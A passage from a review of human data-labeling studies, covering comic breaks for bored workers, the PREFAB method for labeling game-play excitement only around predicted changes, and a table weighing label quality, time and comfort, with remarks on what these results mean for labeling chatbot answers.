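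Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly. The study therefore shows that showing workers a comic can keep them working longer, but it doesn't show that the comic restores their judgement. Many workers can hardly have been tired when they left, since those who rated articles without breaks completed only about five. They probably quit because the work was dull or paid too little.

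If breaks keep bored workers from quitting, average accuracy late in the job could fall even though the breaks helped each worker. A researcher could avoid this problem by comparing the same people's work just before and just after a break, as the Swedish study of nurses did.

### Labeling only the important moments

Another way to reduce the work is to ask for fewer labels. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) studied people who watched recordings of themselves playing a two-minute shooting game and marked how their excitement rose and fell. People normally label the whole recording. The PREFAB method uses a model trained on earlier players to predict when a player's excitement changed, asks for labels only around those moments, and fills in the rest with straight lines.

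Each of the 25 participants labeled one recording in full, one with PREFAB, and one with a version of PREFAB that played each clip once before they labeled it. Compared with full labeling, only the version with previews reduced the mental and physical effort they reported. It also made them more confident. Sixteen participants liked it best, seven preferred full labeling, and two preferred PREFAB without previews.

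The previews used up the time that PREFAB was supposed to save. The selected clips covered 68% of a recording on average. Watching them twice, once as a preview and once to label them, takes 136% as long as the recording, so people would have finished sooner by labeling everything without previews. Previews save time only when the clips cover less than half of the recording, which happened in 3 of 50 sessions. When Moon and colleagues applied the method to a larger dataset of nine games, the clips covered less than half of the recording in only 12% to 25% of sessions, depending on the game.

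PREFAB without previews reduced the amount of video people had to label by about a third, but twelve participants liked it least. Many found it stressful to react to clips that lasted only a few seconds. They also rated the resulting record of their excitement as less accurate.

With previews, people rated the record about as accurate as one from full labeling. These ratings show only that people were similarly satisfied, and a study of 25 people could miss a moderate loss of quality. The researchers also took people's full labels, kept only the important moments, and filled the gaps with straight lines. The result matched the original fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This test shows how much is lost by using straight lines, but it doesn't measure how well people label isolated clips.

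The study didn't test full labeling with a preview, so the preview may have helped more than the shorter task did. The model also needs full labels from earlier players before anyone can skip any labeling. The participants were describing their own feelings, so nobody else could say whether they were right. A labeler who checks a chatbot's facts can't safely skip the dull parts, because the mistake may be in one of them.

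### Comfort, speed and accuracy

The studies that measured label quality rarely found gains in quality, speed and comfort together:

| Study | Quality of labels | Time | Effort and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 4.7 points more agreement with the dataset | 18 seconds longer per comparison | Mostly positive comments |
| Lyu and colleagues | More consistent on repeated pairs | 39% longer | No significant change in effort |
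| Kompatscher and colleagues | Slightly fewer errors, with no significance test reported | 87% more labels in the same time | Harder to use |
| Rzeszotarski and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change | People stayed longer on some tasks |
| Moon and colleagues, with previews | Similar, in participants' own opinion | Usually longer | Less effort, more confidence |

Comfort is a poor guide to accuracy in these results. The experts who compared groups of videos made slightly fewer errors on a screen they found harder to use. PREFAB's participants felt better, but their labels were not shown to be more accurate. A developer might still choose the more comfortable method for the labelers' sake, or to keep them from quitting.

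Labeling speed is just as easy to misread. The group methods produce labels quickly because a program turns each decision into multiple labels, and neither Zhang's team nor Kompatscher's showed with a large sample of real people that the trained robots were better. For chatbots, none of these studies tested whether labels from a faster screen lead to a better reward model.

The two screens with the clearest improvements in quality, DxHF and FARPLS, also made people spend longer on each pair. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time alone, but neither study had a group that was required to spend the same extra time using the plain screen. If such a group had done equally well, a developer could get the same benefit by paying for more reading time, without using a program to direct labelers' attention to particular parts of an answer.
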